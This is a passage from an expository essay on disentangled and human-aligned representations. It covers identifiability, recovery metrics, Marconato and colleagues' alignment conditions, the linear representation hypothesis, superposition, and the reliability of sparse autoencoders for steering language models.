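This establishes agreement between runs. To conclude that the latents match the true factors, Nelson and colleagues also assume perfect reconstruction and a true generative process that hardly distorts distances, which nobody can check from images alone. Even so, an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA was competitive with some of the best disentanglement methods on several synthetic benchmarks. When applied to a large model of cell microscopy images, ICA separated biological variation from batch effects (differences between laboratory runs), which substantially improved results on new kinds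 of data.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, study a different wrong assumption. Many proofs assume that separate parts of an observation are independent once the latents are fixed. But in a chest X-ray, how deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease, and it affects many regions of the image at once. If such violations are small enough, Li and colleagues can still recover the latents exactly up to an invertible map of the whole list. For larger violations, they bound the error. However, such a map can mix the latents by any amount. To recover individual latents, they also need independence and sparsity, and they prove this result only for small violations.

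### Scoring recovery

Researchers test identifiability theorems on artificial data, often with the *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC. They match latents to factors one to one, choosing the matching with the highest average absolute correlation, and use that average as the score. A score near 1 is supposed to show that each latent recovers one factor.

Correlated factors can undermine this. Take the latents m1 = 2s + b and m2 = s + 2b, where s and b have equal variance and correlation ρ. The MCC is

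(2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ),

which is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9. The latents mix the factors to the same degree in both cases, but the second score looks like almost perfect recovery.

Joshi and colleagues studied such failures systematically, using hand-built codes to rule out imperfect training as the cause. MCC reached 0.97 for mixed codes when the factors were correlated. It also rose with the number of latents, even when the latents were random numbers, roughly as √(2 log m / n) for m latents and n samples. With 1,000 latents and 100 samples, that is about 0.37 for a representation with no information about the factors. DCI disentanglement was too low for good codes when the factors were correlated, yet perfect for a code that had lost nine of ten factors.

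The most robust score was R², the share of variance in the factors that a linear model can predict from the latents. But R² measures recovery up to an affine map, so it can't distinguish the mixed code from the plain one. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no single metric is trustworthy in every setting. This is a particular problem for the newest theorems, because several of them allow correlated factors, and MCC gives false positives when factors are correlated.

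### What remains free

Even when every assumption holds and the scores are reliable, most of these results do not determine the element-wise map. If we replace the size s in the true process with t(s), where t is smooth and invertible, and the decoder applies the inverse of t before drawing the image, the images do not change. Independent factors are still independent, two images that shared a size still share it, and an intervention on size still changes only one latent. Each latent affects the same pixels, and perpendicular effects stay perpendicular because t changes only their length.

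None of these assumptions can therefore distinguish s from s¹⁰, a latent that is under 0.001 for every object smaller than half the maximum size. Smoothness does exclude the shuffled code. A continuous invertible function of one number must always rise or always fall, so the latent will either consistently increase or consistently decrease with size. Nelson and colleagues and Wu restrict the map further with assumptions about distances between images or the shapes of distributions, but these need not match the scale on which a person judges size.

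## The view that latents must also map simply onto human concepts

Even when an identifiability theorem guarantees that a latent encodes only size, people may not recognise it as size. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) call a representation interpretable if it lets a machine and a particular person communicate, which requires that a latent and a concept with the same name also have the same meaning. Each latent must therefore depend on only one concept, through a map that the person can follow. They call this alignment.

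### Giving a latent a name

Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each of the person's own concepts, and a display that shows the latents. Turning a knob is an intervention because it changes the object. If the person turns the size knob, sees the latent m1 change and can understand how it changes, they name m1 "size". Marconato and colleagues call this step *name transfer*.

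Few people have such knobs, so they usually collect images labelled with the concepts, run them through the encoder and look for latents that match the labels. If the model learned from labelled concepts, the latents get their names from the labels, but people should still be able to check the match.

Good predictions can't replace this check, because a model can predict well even when its concepts have the wrong names. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that names two digits in Latin. Its concept "unum" (one) matches the English "zero", and its "nulla" (none) matches "one". Translating between the two vocabularies causes no contradiction, so someone has to match the concepts directly and then swap the labels.

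In name transfer, someone changes the object and looks at the latents, whereas people usually explore a model by changing a latent and looking at the decoder's output. The test therefore works for models without a decoder, but it doesn't show what happens when someone forces a latent to a new value. Mueller and colleagues studied language-model latents that mostly predicted one factor each but changed several when forced. Those latents could do well on this test.

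### The two conditions of alignment

For now, assume that the person's concepts are generative factors and can change separately. Alignment requires every latent that the person is meant to read to have the form

mⱼ = μⱼ( G_π(j), Nⱼ ).

Here π(j) is the number of the concept that latent j carries, μⱼ is the map from that concept to the latent, and Nⱼ is independent noise. Marconato and colleagues place two conditions on π and μ:

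1. D1: as long as G_π(j) is fixed, mⱼ does not change, even if someone forces all the other factors to new values. Every concept on the person's list must also have at least one latent.
2. D2: averaged over the noise, mⱼ either always rises or always falls as its concept increases. In symbols, either E[μⱼ(g′, Nⱼ)] > E[μⱼ(g, Nⱼ)] for all g′ > g, or E[μⱼ(g′, Nⱼ)] < E[μⱼ(g, Nⱼ)] for all g′ > g.

D1 lets the person work out which knob goes with which latent, and D2 lets them predict the effect of the next turn of a knob. D2 also rules out latents that never change, which the causal definition allowed.

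A model may also have latents that nobody is meant to read, such as ones that help reconstruct the image, and these can mix any factors. But under D1, a readable latent must not mix its factor with any other, including factors the person doesn't understand. For example, a latent that combines size with a property of the lighting that has no name fails D1.

Marconato and colleagues chose monotonicity by looking for maps that clearly preserve meaning. Reordering and rescaling the latents both preserve it, and monotonic maps include these as well as curved maps. They describe D2 as a conservative guarantee that a person can transfer names, and allow stricter versions for particular applications. The 2023 paper is theoretical and contains no experiment with people, so this guarantee is a conjecture about psychology. The latent s¹⁰ is a reason to doubt it, because it satisfies both conditions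 but hardly changes across the lower half of the size range.

The 2023 version also added the noise, which the 2022 version in *GlanceNets* lacked. This makes the definition more realistic but weaker, because D2 constrains only the average. If m1 is the size plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an object of size 0.35 gets a lower reading than one of size 0.25 about 24 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this rises to 47 per cent. D2 holds in both cases, but in the second the person would need a great many readings to notice any response to size.

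### Why D1 is the causal definition again

The causal definition requires each latent to have some factor with an EMPIDA of 0. This means that after intervening to set that factor, intervening on the others as well never changes the latent's distribution. Marconato and colleagues prove in two steps that D1 is equivalent to this causal definition.

To get from D1 to an EMPIDA of 0:

1. By D1, the distribution of mⱼ given all the factors depends only on its own factor, so we can write it as p(mⱼ | g).
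2. Force that factor to g and let the others vary. The distribution of mⱼ is now an average of p(mⱼ | g) over the others' values. They make no difference, so the average is just p(mⱼ | g).
3. Force the others as well. The distribution is still p(mⱼ | g), so the two distributions never disagree.

The proof of the other direction is by contradiction. Suppose mⱼ has an EMPIDA of 0 with size but also depends on brightness. Forcing only the size gives mⱼ a distribution averaged over all brightnesses. Since even the largest disagreement with this average is zero, also forcing the brightness to any value must give the same distribution. Brightness then has no effect on mⱼ, which contradicts the assumption.

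This argument doesn't cover the part of D1 that requires a latent for every concept. The code m1 = s, m2 = s has an EMPIDA of 0 throughout, yet nobody can read brightness from it. Otherwise, D1 restates the causal definition, and D2 is the new requirement.

### The three codes on the display

The table starts with an object of size 0.25 and brightness 0.80. It shows the value of m1 as a person turns the size knob up in steps of 0.1, and then after they return the size to 0.25 and lower the brightness to 0.60.

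| Code | s = 0.25 | s = 0.35 | s = 0.45 | s = 0.55 | s = 0.25, b = 0.60 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Pass | Pass |
| Mixed | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.425 | Fail | – |
| Shuffled | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.95 | Pass | Fail |

In the mixed code, m1 rises steadily with size, but both latents change when the person turns either knob, so neither can be called "size" or "brightness". D2 doesn't apply, because neither latent is a function of a single concept.

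In the shuffled code, m1 does not change when the brightness knob turns, so it passes D1. It falls on the first two turns of the size knob and rises on the third. After two turns, the person would wrongly expect it to keep falling.

Alignment is therefore strictly stronger than disentanglement. Every aligned representation is disentangled, because D1 is one of the two conditions for alignment, but the shuffled code is disentangled without being aligned.

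Measures that compare whole representations can't replace this test. Researchers often compare a model with people, or with another model, by checking whether the same inputs lie close together in both. The distance between any two objects in the mixed code is exactly 1/√2 times their distance in the plain code, so this comparison can't distinguish the two codes. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that such similarities offer clues but don't guarantee that a model uses concepts people understand the way people do.

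The gap between alignment and identifiability is narrower. Smooth, invertible element-wise changes are monotonic, so a theorem that recovers the factors up to such changes also guarantees D2. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that, with monotonic maps, this kind of identifiability matches alignment for separate factors. The remaining difference is that the theorems recover generative factors, while alignment is about a person's concepts.

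### Whose concepts?

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues could not observe the person's concepts, so they assumed that some of the generative factors could stand in for them. That assumption is reasonable for the position and shape of a sprite, or for hair colour and nose size in photographs of celebrities. The 2023 framework drops it and treats the machine and the person as two observers of the same image. D1 and D2 then apply to the map between the latents the machine computes and the concepts the person recognises.

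Generative factors are a poor target for latents because they include everything that determines the image, whether or not it means anything to anyone. Marconato and colleagues mention the biological processes that make an apple look ripe. Most people know nothing about these processes, although anyone with normal colour vision can see that the apple is red. If a latent separates wavelengths that a colour-blind person can't tell apart, it matches none of that person's concepts, so they have no name for it.

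Concepts also differ between people who see equally well. A doctor may need the notion "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, while it means nothing to the patient. A representation can therefore be aligned with the doctor's concepts but not with the patient's.

The teapot images of Eastwood and Williams vary in their amounts of red, green and blue. A model that copied each amount into its own latent would be perfectly disentangled, but its latents wouldn't match the concepts of a painter who thinks in terms of hue and lightness. Making a grey teapot lighter would change all three latents, so the painter couldn't call any of them "lightness". In principle, for someone whose two concepts were the sum and the difference of size and brightness, even the mixed code would be aligned, and the plain code would fail D1.

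*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) gives a theory of recovery in which a concept is a linear function of the underlying variables, but need not be one of those variables. It aims to recover only the concepts of interest, up to linear transformations.

Replacing factors with concepts complicates the knobs. In the 2023 framework's causal diagram, the concepts and the latents both come from the image, and neither affects the other. Changing what the person thinks about a teapot would not change its picture or the latents. A knob has to change the teapot itself, and there may be several ways to do that. Repainting a teapot or moving a lamp can make it look lighter, but the latents may respond differently to each. The formal definition averages over the possible causes of a given concept value, so whether a latent counts as aligned can depend on which causes are common in the data.

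This requirement is also hard to meet in practice, because the labels should come from the person who will read the latents. Marconato and colleagues note that labels from online sources or language models may leave out a concept the person needs, or merge several people's meanings under one word. They suggest training on such generic labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person, or asking that person only about the concepts that are least aligned. Nobody can yet do the second reliably, because it requires estimating alignment without a full set of labels.

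### Concepts a person doesn't have yet

Using a person's current concepts as the target also causes problems if those concepts have gaps. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But on a globe of radius 1, going down to a depth of 0.1 at the equator shortens both distances from 1.57 to 1.41, measured along the sphere at that depth. The person can't explain this without the concept of depth.

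Parisini and colleagues call a missing concept *frustrating* if it makes the known ones appear to contradict each other. To detect this, they compare two known concepts with a third direction that a model has found without labels. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁₃ · S₂₃),

where Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S₁₃ and S₂₃ are their similarities to the third direction. For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, so Z₁₂ is negative. Depth opposes both, so S₁₃ and S₂₃ are negative and their product is positive. The signs differ, which reveals the gap.

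They tested the idea on 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat Earth, using a score based on the size of such contradictions. When they measured similarity by its effect on the model's predictions, the score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005). When they used ordinary geometric similarity, the score did not clearly distinguish the two (p = 0.12).

A model could align one latent with each of the traveller's distances and satisfy D1 and D2 without having a readable latent for depth. The traveller would understand every latent and still have an incomplete picture of the world. It may then be better for the person to learn a new concept than for the model to be limited to the old ones. The definition permits this because it applies to whatever vocabulary the person has, but D1 and D2 don't indicate when that vocabulary is too small.

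### Blocks of compatible concepts

D1 and D2 are too strict for some representations that people read easily. The sine and cosine of an angle, for example, fail D2 because each both rises and falls as the angle increases. A model may also use three latents for a sprite's shape, one each for square, ellipse and heart, and shape has no order along which a latent could rise.

Marconato and colleagues therefore define *block-wise alignment*. It divides the concepts and the latents into blocks and requires, for every block B of latents,

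m_B = μ_B( G_Π(B), N_B ),

where Π(B) is the matching block of concepts. The new D1 forbids mixing between blocks but allows it within them. The new D2 requires that μ_B be invertible on average, so that the latents determine the concepts, and *simulatable*, meaning that the person can work out its effects for themselves.

People who hold this view usually use map coordinates as their example of harmless mixing. A place 3 km east and 4 km north of a town is 4.95 km north-east and 0.71 km north-west of it. Both new coordinates mix the old ones, yet anyone who can use a map can follow them. If we applied the same rotation to nose shape and sky colour, each latent would depend on both, and a person would find it hard to work out how they had been combined.

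An invertible map isn't enough, even for position. Marconato and colleagues mention conformal maps, which preserve angles but can bend straight lines and change distances. One such map sends (x, y) to (x² − y², 2xy), and it is invertible if both coordinates are positive. It moves the place above from (3, 4) to (−7, 24). Few people could predict that one kilometre further east, the result would be (0, 32).

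The rotation is the same for the map as for the nose and the sky, so the formula can't be used to separate the two cases. They differ in which concepts people can combine in their heads, which Marconato and colleagues concede is difficult to define because it depends on the person's knowledge and mental limits. The strictness of the definition also depends on how concepts are grouped into blocks. If someone puts every concept into a single block, any invertible code meets the new D1, including the mixed code, and only the requirement that the map be "simulatable" can still rule a code out. Block-wise alignment probably describes what people want, but it can't be used to settle a dispute about a particular representation until someone tests whether readers can follow the map.

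### Concepts that cause one another

So far, changing one factor has left the others unchanged, but heating a piece of metal also changes its colour. Suter and colleagues excluded such causally linked factors from their definition. Marconato and colleagues treat the link as part of what "temperature" means to a person, who would not give that name to a latent if changing it had no matching effect on the latent for colour.

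They show that block-wise alignment already handles this. Suppose m1 is the temperature in Celsius, m2 is the colour and m3 is the temperature in Fahrenheit.

| What the person does | m1 (Celsius) | m2 (colour) | m3 (Fahrenheit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heats the metal from 700 to 1,000 °C | 700 → 1,000 | dull red → orange | 1,292 → 1,832 |
| Forces the colour to change | no change | changes | no change |
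| Heats the metal while forcing its colour to stay the same | 700 → 1,000 | no change | 1,292 → 1,832 |

The latents don't need causal links among themselves. The encoder computes all of them from the metal, so a temperature change that also changes the metal's colour shows up in both latents. Setting both properties directly breaks the link between them in the world, and the latents then change separately. Marconato and colleagues conclude that name transfer can succeed here too, as long as not too many factors change at a time.

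### When the model has causal rules of its own

The latents tracked the metal correctly because the encoder encoded it again after each change. When nobody can make the change or see its result, a person has to use the model to predict what would happen. That prediction depends on rules for how a change in one latent affects the others.

There are now two ways to predict the effect of heating. One uses the person's own causal knowledge to work out what happens to their concepts, then translates the result into latents. The other translates the heating into a change of latent and applies the model's rules. If β is the aligned map from concepts H to latents m, the two routes agree when

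β[ p(H | do(Hᵢ ← h)) ] = p( m | do(mⱼ ← β(h)) ),

where latent j carries concept i and β on the left translates a whole distribution. If this holds for every possible intervention, including those on several concepts at once, the model's rules form an *aligned causal abstraction* of the person's. Marconato and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work on causal abstraction, which compares causal models but doesn't require the map between their values to be one a person can follow.

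If people are to reason about changes with the model's own rules, aligned latents are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the latent m1 is perfectly aligned with temperature and m2 with colour, but the model has no rule that links them. A person who knows that heating metal can change its colour would expect both latents to change. The model's rules change only m1 and produce very hot metal with the colour of cold metal. The person would draw a false conclusion from the model, even though both latents have the right names.

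### How much alignment is enough?

Marconato and colleagues don't claim that alignment guarantees understanding. Readers may misinterpret an explanation built from perfectly aligned latents if they are inattentive or confused, or if the explanation contains too much information. How an explanation is presented matters about as much as its content, and their framework doesn't cover presentation.

A latent doesn't have to match a human concept perfectly. People communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so small differences should do little harm. How large a difference is acceptable depends on the application.

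Alignment may also be necessary only where people use it. If a model sorts apples into ripe and unripe, only the concepts in its explanations have to be aligned, and perhaps only for some of their values, such as red but not blue. This relaxation is sensible, but it means the shuffled code is aligned for someone who only meets objects with sizes between 0.2 and 0.3, because m1 rises steadily with size within any one bin. They would have no reason to suspect a problem until they met a slightly larger object. If people have checked a name only on familiar cases, they can rely on it only for those cases.

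### Aligned explanations of the wrong thing

Some models compute their predictions directly from latents that people are meant to read. Others are not designed to have readable latents, so a separate program, called an *explainer*, later extracts concepts from the model's internal numbers. In the second case, the extracted concepts must align with the person's concepts. *Faithfulness* is a separate property, which holds when the extracted concepts reflect what the model represents and uses.

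An explanation can be faithful without being aligned with human concepts, and vice versa. If a model uses the mixed code internally, an explainer that reports m1 = 0.525 is faithful, but the reader can't interpret the number. If the model instead relied only on the background, an explainer that measured the object's size and brightness from the image would give aligned concepts unrelated to the prediction.

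In the first case, the explainer can do better by reporting m1 + m2 and m1 − m2, which are the size and the brightness. These are aligned, and they lose no information because anyone can convert them back into m1 and m2. Marconato and colleagues regard such an invertible translation as a solid basis for faithfulness, but learning one can take an enormous number of labelled examples if the model's own latents are not aligned.

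I think the latents themselves should be simple even if a program can translate them, because the translation needs more labelled data and is less reliable. In the shuffled code, a ten-row table recovers the size exactly, so a person could read the table's output and ignore m1. But even someone who knows where the bins lie needs nine labelled objects to fill in the table, whereas two are enough to fix a straight line. One wrong row would also make the explanation wrong for a tenth of all objects.

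Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, study how many labels are needed to translate latents into human concepts. They assume that some method has already recovered the factors up to reordering and element-wise changes. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the latents, with a penalty that tends to keep or drop all the features derived from one latent together. They then choose the one-to-one matching between concepts and latents with the greatest total weight. One version handles linear maps and nonlinear maps built from functions chosen beforehand, and another allows any invertible element-wise map.

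They fault the earlier work for offering no guarantee that the learned concepts are correct and no estimate of how many labels are needed. They also object that the 2023 framework needs labelled interventions. Their claim that *GlanceNets* assumes independent concepts is too strong, since Marconato and colleagues allow the factors there to be correlated through common causes and exclude only causal effects between them.

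The guarantee from Fokkema and colleagues is limited. For the linear version, they bound the error for a given number of labels, but the theorem requires the correlation between any two latents to stay below 1/14, or about 0.07. Size and brightness on the toys from the two factories are far more strongly correlated than that. For the more flexible version, the guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. Fokkema and colleagues report that both versions work well with few labels in their experiments, even when the latents are not fully disentangled. But their main theory assumes that the person's concepts match the true causal variables, up to order and element-wise changes, so it would not cover the painter who thinks in lightness while the images vary in red, green and blue. An extension comes closer to that case by letting a concept depend on a group of causal variables.

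## The view that directions matter and coordinates do not

We can recover both factors exactly from the mixed code without a ten-row table, because size is m1 + m2 and brightness is m1 − m2. If we draw m1 and m2 as the axes of a plane, each factor has its own straight direction, though neither direction runs along an axis.

Many researchers who study large networks think the axes were never important. They count factors as separate when each has its own direction, even if the coordinates mix them. Like people who hold the other views, they think a person should see one concept at a time. In terms of alignment, D1 should hold for whatever number the person reads, but that number need not be a coordinate of the network.

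### Arbitrary axes

In some parts of a network, an engineer could change the axes without changing anything the network computes. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compare words through two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k, and use only their dot product. Take any invertible matrix Λ, multiply every query by it, and multiply every key by its inverse transpose:

(Λq) · (Λ⁻ᵀk) = q · k.

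Every comparison gives the same result, even if Λ thoroughly mixes the coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim that fails under such a change describes one way of writing the parameters, not the function the model computes. The claim that one query coordinate is unmixed would fail under such a change.

Separately trained copies of a model also differ in their axes. Nelson and colleagues cite a theorem that, for models that predict the next word, ideal training fixes the last layer's latents only up to an invertible linear map. They compared two copies of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The average mismatch was 22 per cent of the width of the latent space after the best reordering of the latents, and 13 per cent after the best linear map.

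*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the network decides whether this relation matches across the two pairs. A natural method is to judge each pair and then compare the two judgements. An earlier study had looked for groups of neurons that carried these judgements and found none. When the researchers rotated the axes of a hidden layer, they found both judgements.

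Rotation can also improve ordinary autoencoders. Their average score for modularity (how far each latent encodes only one factor) was 0.39 across four image collections. Nelson and colleagues raised it to 0.65 by choosing new axes with linear ICA, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. They used labels to choose the training settings, so this is a best case, but it suggests that much of the apparent mixing came from the choice of axes.

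The axes do matter in many layers, though, because these layers apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes turned by 45°, the same point can be written (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Changing the axes therefore changes the computation, so there is still some reason to look at individual neurons in these layers.

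### The linear representation hypothesis

The general claim that networks represent features as directions is the *linear representation hypothesis*. A *feature* here is any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the network. Its *activations* are the values its neurons take for a given input. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activations h as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If concepts can also vary in strength, this becomes

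h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ its strength. For the mixed code, (m1, m2) = s · (½, ½) + b · (½, −½).

Geiger and colleagues trace the idea to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1986. It attracted wider attention in 2013, when researchers found that the vectors for "king" and "queen" differed by roughly the same amount as those for "man" and "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pattern held unevenly, with one set of word vectors solving 75 per cent of the analogies in its original test but under 30 per cent in a larger one. Work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022 gave the hypothesis its current name and popularity. Two years later, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's language models, and the model wrote about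 the bridge when they amplified that direction.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses has a direction. Counterexamples include days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is only that some features have directions. Lee and colleagues object that this version is hard to refute, because failing to find one direction doesn't count against it. They want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data.

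Their example of why the definition matters is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Readouts of whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99 per cent of the time. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can easily convert one description into the other, but the conversion isn't linear. Someone who tested only for black and white could therefore conclude that the network has no clear direction for the pieces, when it has one for a slightly different concept.

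### More features than neurons

Someone who wants unmixed coordinates can rotate the axes of the mixed code, which has two factors and two latents, so that each factor gets its own axis. This is impossible if a network represents more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*.

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

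Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. The dot product of the activations with each direction is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for the other two. Replacing negative readings with zero makes all three correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, their readings are 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out, leaving the same activations as when none is present. The arrangement works only when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once.

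The first neuron responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. Choosing new axes doesn't fix this. An axis is unaffected by a feature only if it is perpendicular to that feature's direction, and in a plane it can be perpendicular to at most one of the three, so every axis responds to at least two features.

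Larger networks have room for many more features. Two random directions among 1,000 neurons typically have a cosine of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so they barely interfere. If 20 other features are present at strength 1, their combined effect on one reading is typically about √(20/1000), or 0.14. A network can therefore store far more than 1,000 features with small errors if only a few are present at once. This is useful for predicting text, because a vast number of topics matter occasionally but very few matter in any one sentence.

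The same geometry weakens some of the evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers had reported that concepts which can vary separately have perpendicular directions, but Lee and colleagues note that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "disentanglement" to mean that features have perpendicular directions, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. According to the paper, directions in real models are rarely perfectly perpendicular.

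### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

The most direct way to find a direction is a *linear probe*. A researcher labels inputs for one concept and trains a set of weights w so that w · h, plus a constant, predicts the label. The probe can be used to read the concept, but not necessarily to change it. Suppose a new code has latents m1 = s + b and m2 = b, where s is size and b is brightness. When the object grows, the latents move along (1, 0). But size is m1 − m2, so the probe for size is (1, −1). Adding 0.1 times the probe to the latents raises the size by 0.2 but also lowers the brightness by 0.1. Both kinds of direction are stored as lists of the same length, but Yao and colleagues note that they transform differently when the axes change, so neither can be converted into the other without further assumptions.

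A probe also finds only concepts that somebody thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It takes the activations h of a trained network and re-expresses them as a longer list of latents z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of the matrix W_dec is a candidate feature direction, with its length fixed at 1, and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. Training minimises

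‖h − ĥ‖² + α · Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises active latents, which trains the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from only a few of them. A common variant, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

The sparsity penalty makes coordinates matter again. Without it, one could mix the latents in any invertible way and undo the mixing in the decoder. Yao and colleagues point out that the penalty reduces this freedom to reordering the latents and flipping their signs. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders no longer treat neurons as the unit of meaning, but they read individual latents in a longer list and want each to carry one concept. This matches the view that each factor should have its own latent, without the requirement that the list be short.

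Sparsity picks out the right latents only if the features are sparse. Rotating the plain code gives the latents (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2, scaled so that both codes preserve distances. For an object with s = 1 and b = 0, the penalty is 1 for the plain code and 1.41 for the rotated code, so it favours the plain code. But in the running example, nearly every object has both some size and some brightness. Averaged over all objects, the penalty is 1 for the plain code and 0.94 for the rotated code, so it favours mixing. The difference s − b can be negative, so it needs one latent for each sign, but this doesn't change the total penalty. Sparse autoencoders are therefore better suited to rare topics in text than to properties that everything has.

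### Four concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues tested these methods on sentences whose concepts they knew. Most latents predicted one concept but changed several when the researchers set their values directly.

A random grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
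- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

They repeated positive science sentences more often in the training data to correlate science with positive sentiment, up to a complete correlation. The test sentences had no such correlation.

They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The first two were ReLU and Top-K autoencoders. The third, SpADE, makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder, is trained on the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences. They compared these with labelled linear probes, the original neurons, an untrained autoencoder, and public autoencoders trained on ordinary text.

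The probes matched the concepts much better than any autoencoder did, at least until the training correlation reached 0.9. Probes and SpADE were stable up to a correlation of 0.5, while the shift autoencoder was stable even at 1, as its theory predicts. The public autoencoders did about as well as those trained on the artificial sentences, so a large general dataset may adequately replace one built around the concepts.

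DCI disentanglement was high for all the autoencoders and lower for the original neurons, which supports the case for looking beyond neurons. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many latents. To find out how many, Mueller and colleagues limited the number of latents a probe could use, then raised the limit. Performance usually levelled off at about ten latents, even for these simple concepts, but with ReLU autoencoders it was still improving at that point.

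For the steering test, they found the latent that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "past" or "science", and set it to five times its highest activation in training. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the intervention could change the result. Probes on the final layer then measured the change in every concept. *Selectivity* divides the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. *Independence* divides the same change by the sum of the changes that the other concepts' latents cause in the intended value.

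| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

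All the averages are below 1, so the side effects on the seven to nine other values added up to more than the intended effect. The intended effect was still larger than the average side effect, roughly two to two and a half times as large at a selectivity of 0.29 and roughly six to eight times at 0.84. The latents did favour their own concepts, but someone who turned one up could not count on the rest of the sentence staying the same. Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently make the side effects worse, so it can't be their main cause.

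Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that Mueller and colleagues steered with the wrong latents. Arad and colleagues had found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with latents chosen for their effect on the final probes. The intended effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. This only partly answers the objection, because they chose latents for large effects and did nothing to avoid side effects. Setting a latent to five times its maximum also pushes the network well outside its normal range, and gentler steering might be more selective.

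### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call it *feature splitting* when a concept is spread over several latents, as in this experiment. It can be fairly harmless. If an autoencoder has separate latents for physics and medicine but none for science, a reader can understand each of them, although neither alone shows whether a text is about science. But the split depends on the autoencoder. Earlier work by Leask and colleagues found that autoencoders with different numbers of latents learn different ones, so there may be no single correct level of detail.

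*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "city" and "Paris", each of length 1, and a text about Paris activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder that uses one latent for each direction has a penalty of 2. If its Paris latent instead points halfway between the two directions, that latent alone can rebuild the same activations at a strength of 1.41. This lowers the penalty to 1.41, so training favours it. The city latent then responds to London, Lima and Lagos but not to Paris. A person who looked at its strongest examples would call it "city" and have no reason to suspect the exception. The city latent fails D1 because its value depends on which city the text is about. Training favours absorption in top-K autoencoders for a similar reason, since absorbing "city" frees one of the k places for another latent.

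### Repeated runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that training a sparse autoencoder again from a different random start often gives different latents. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, different random starts shared only 30 per cent of features. If sparse autoencoders found the features a network uses, the latents should be the same each time. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to break up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

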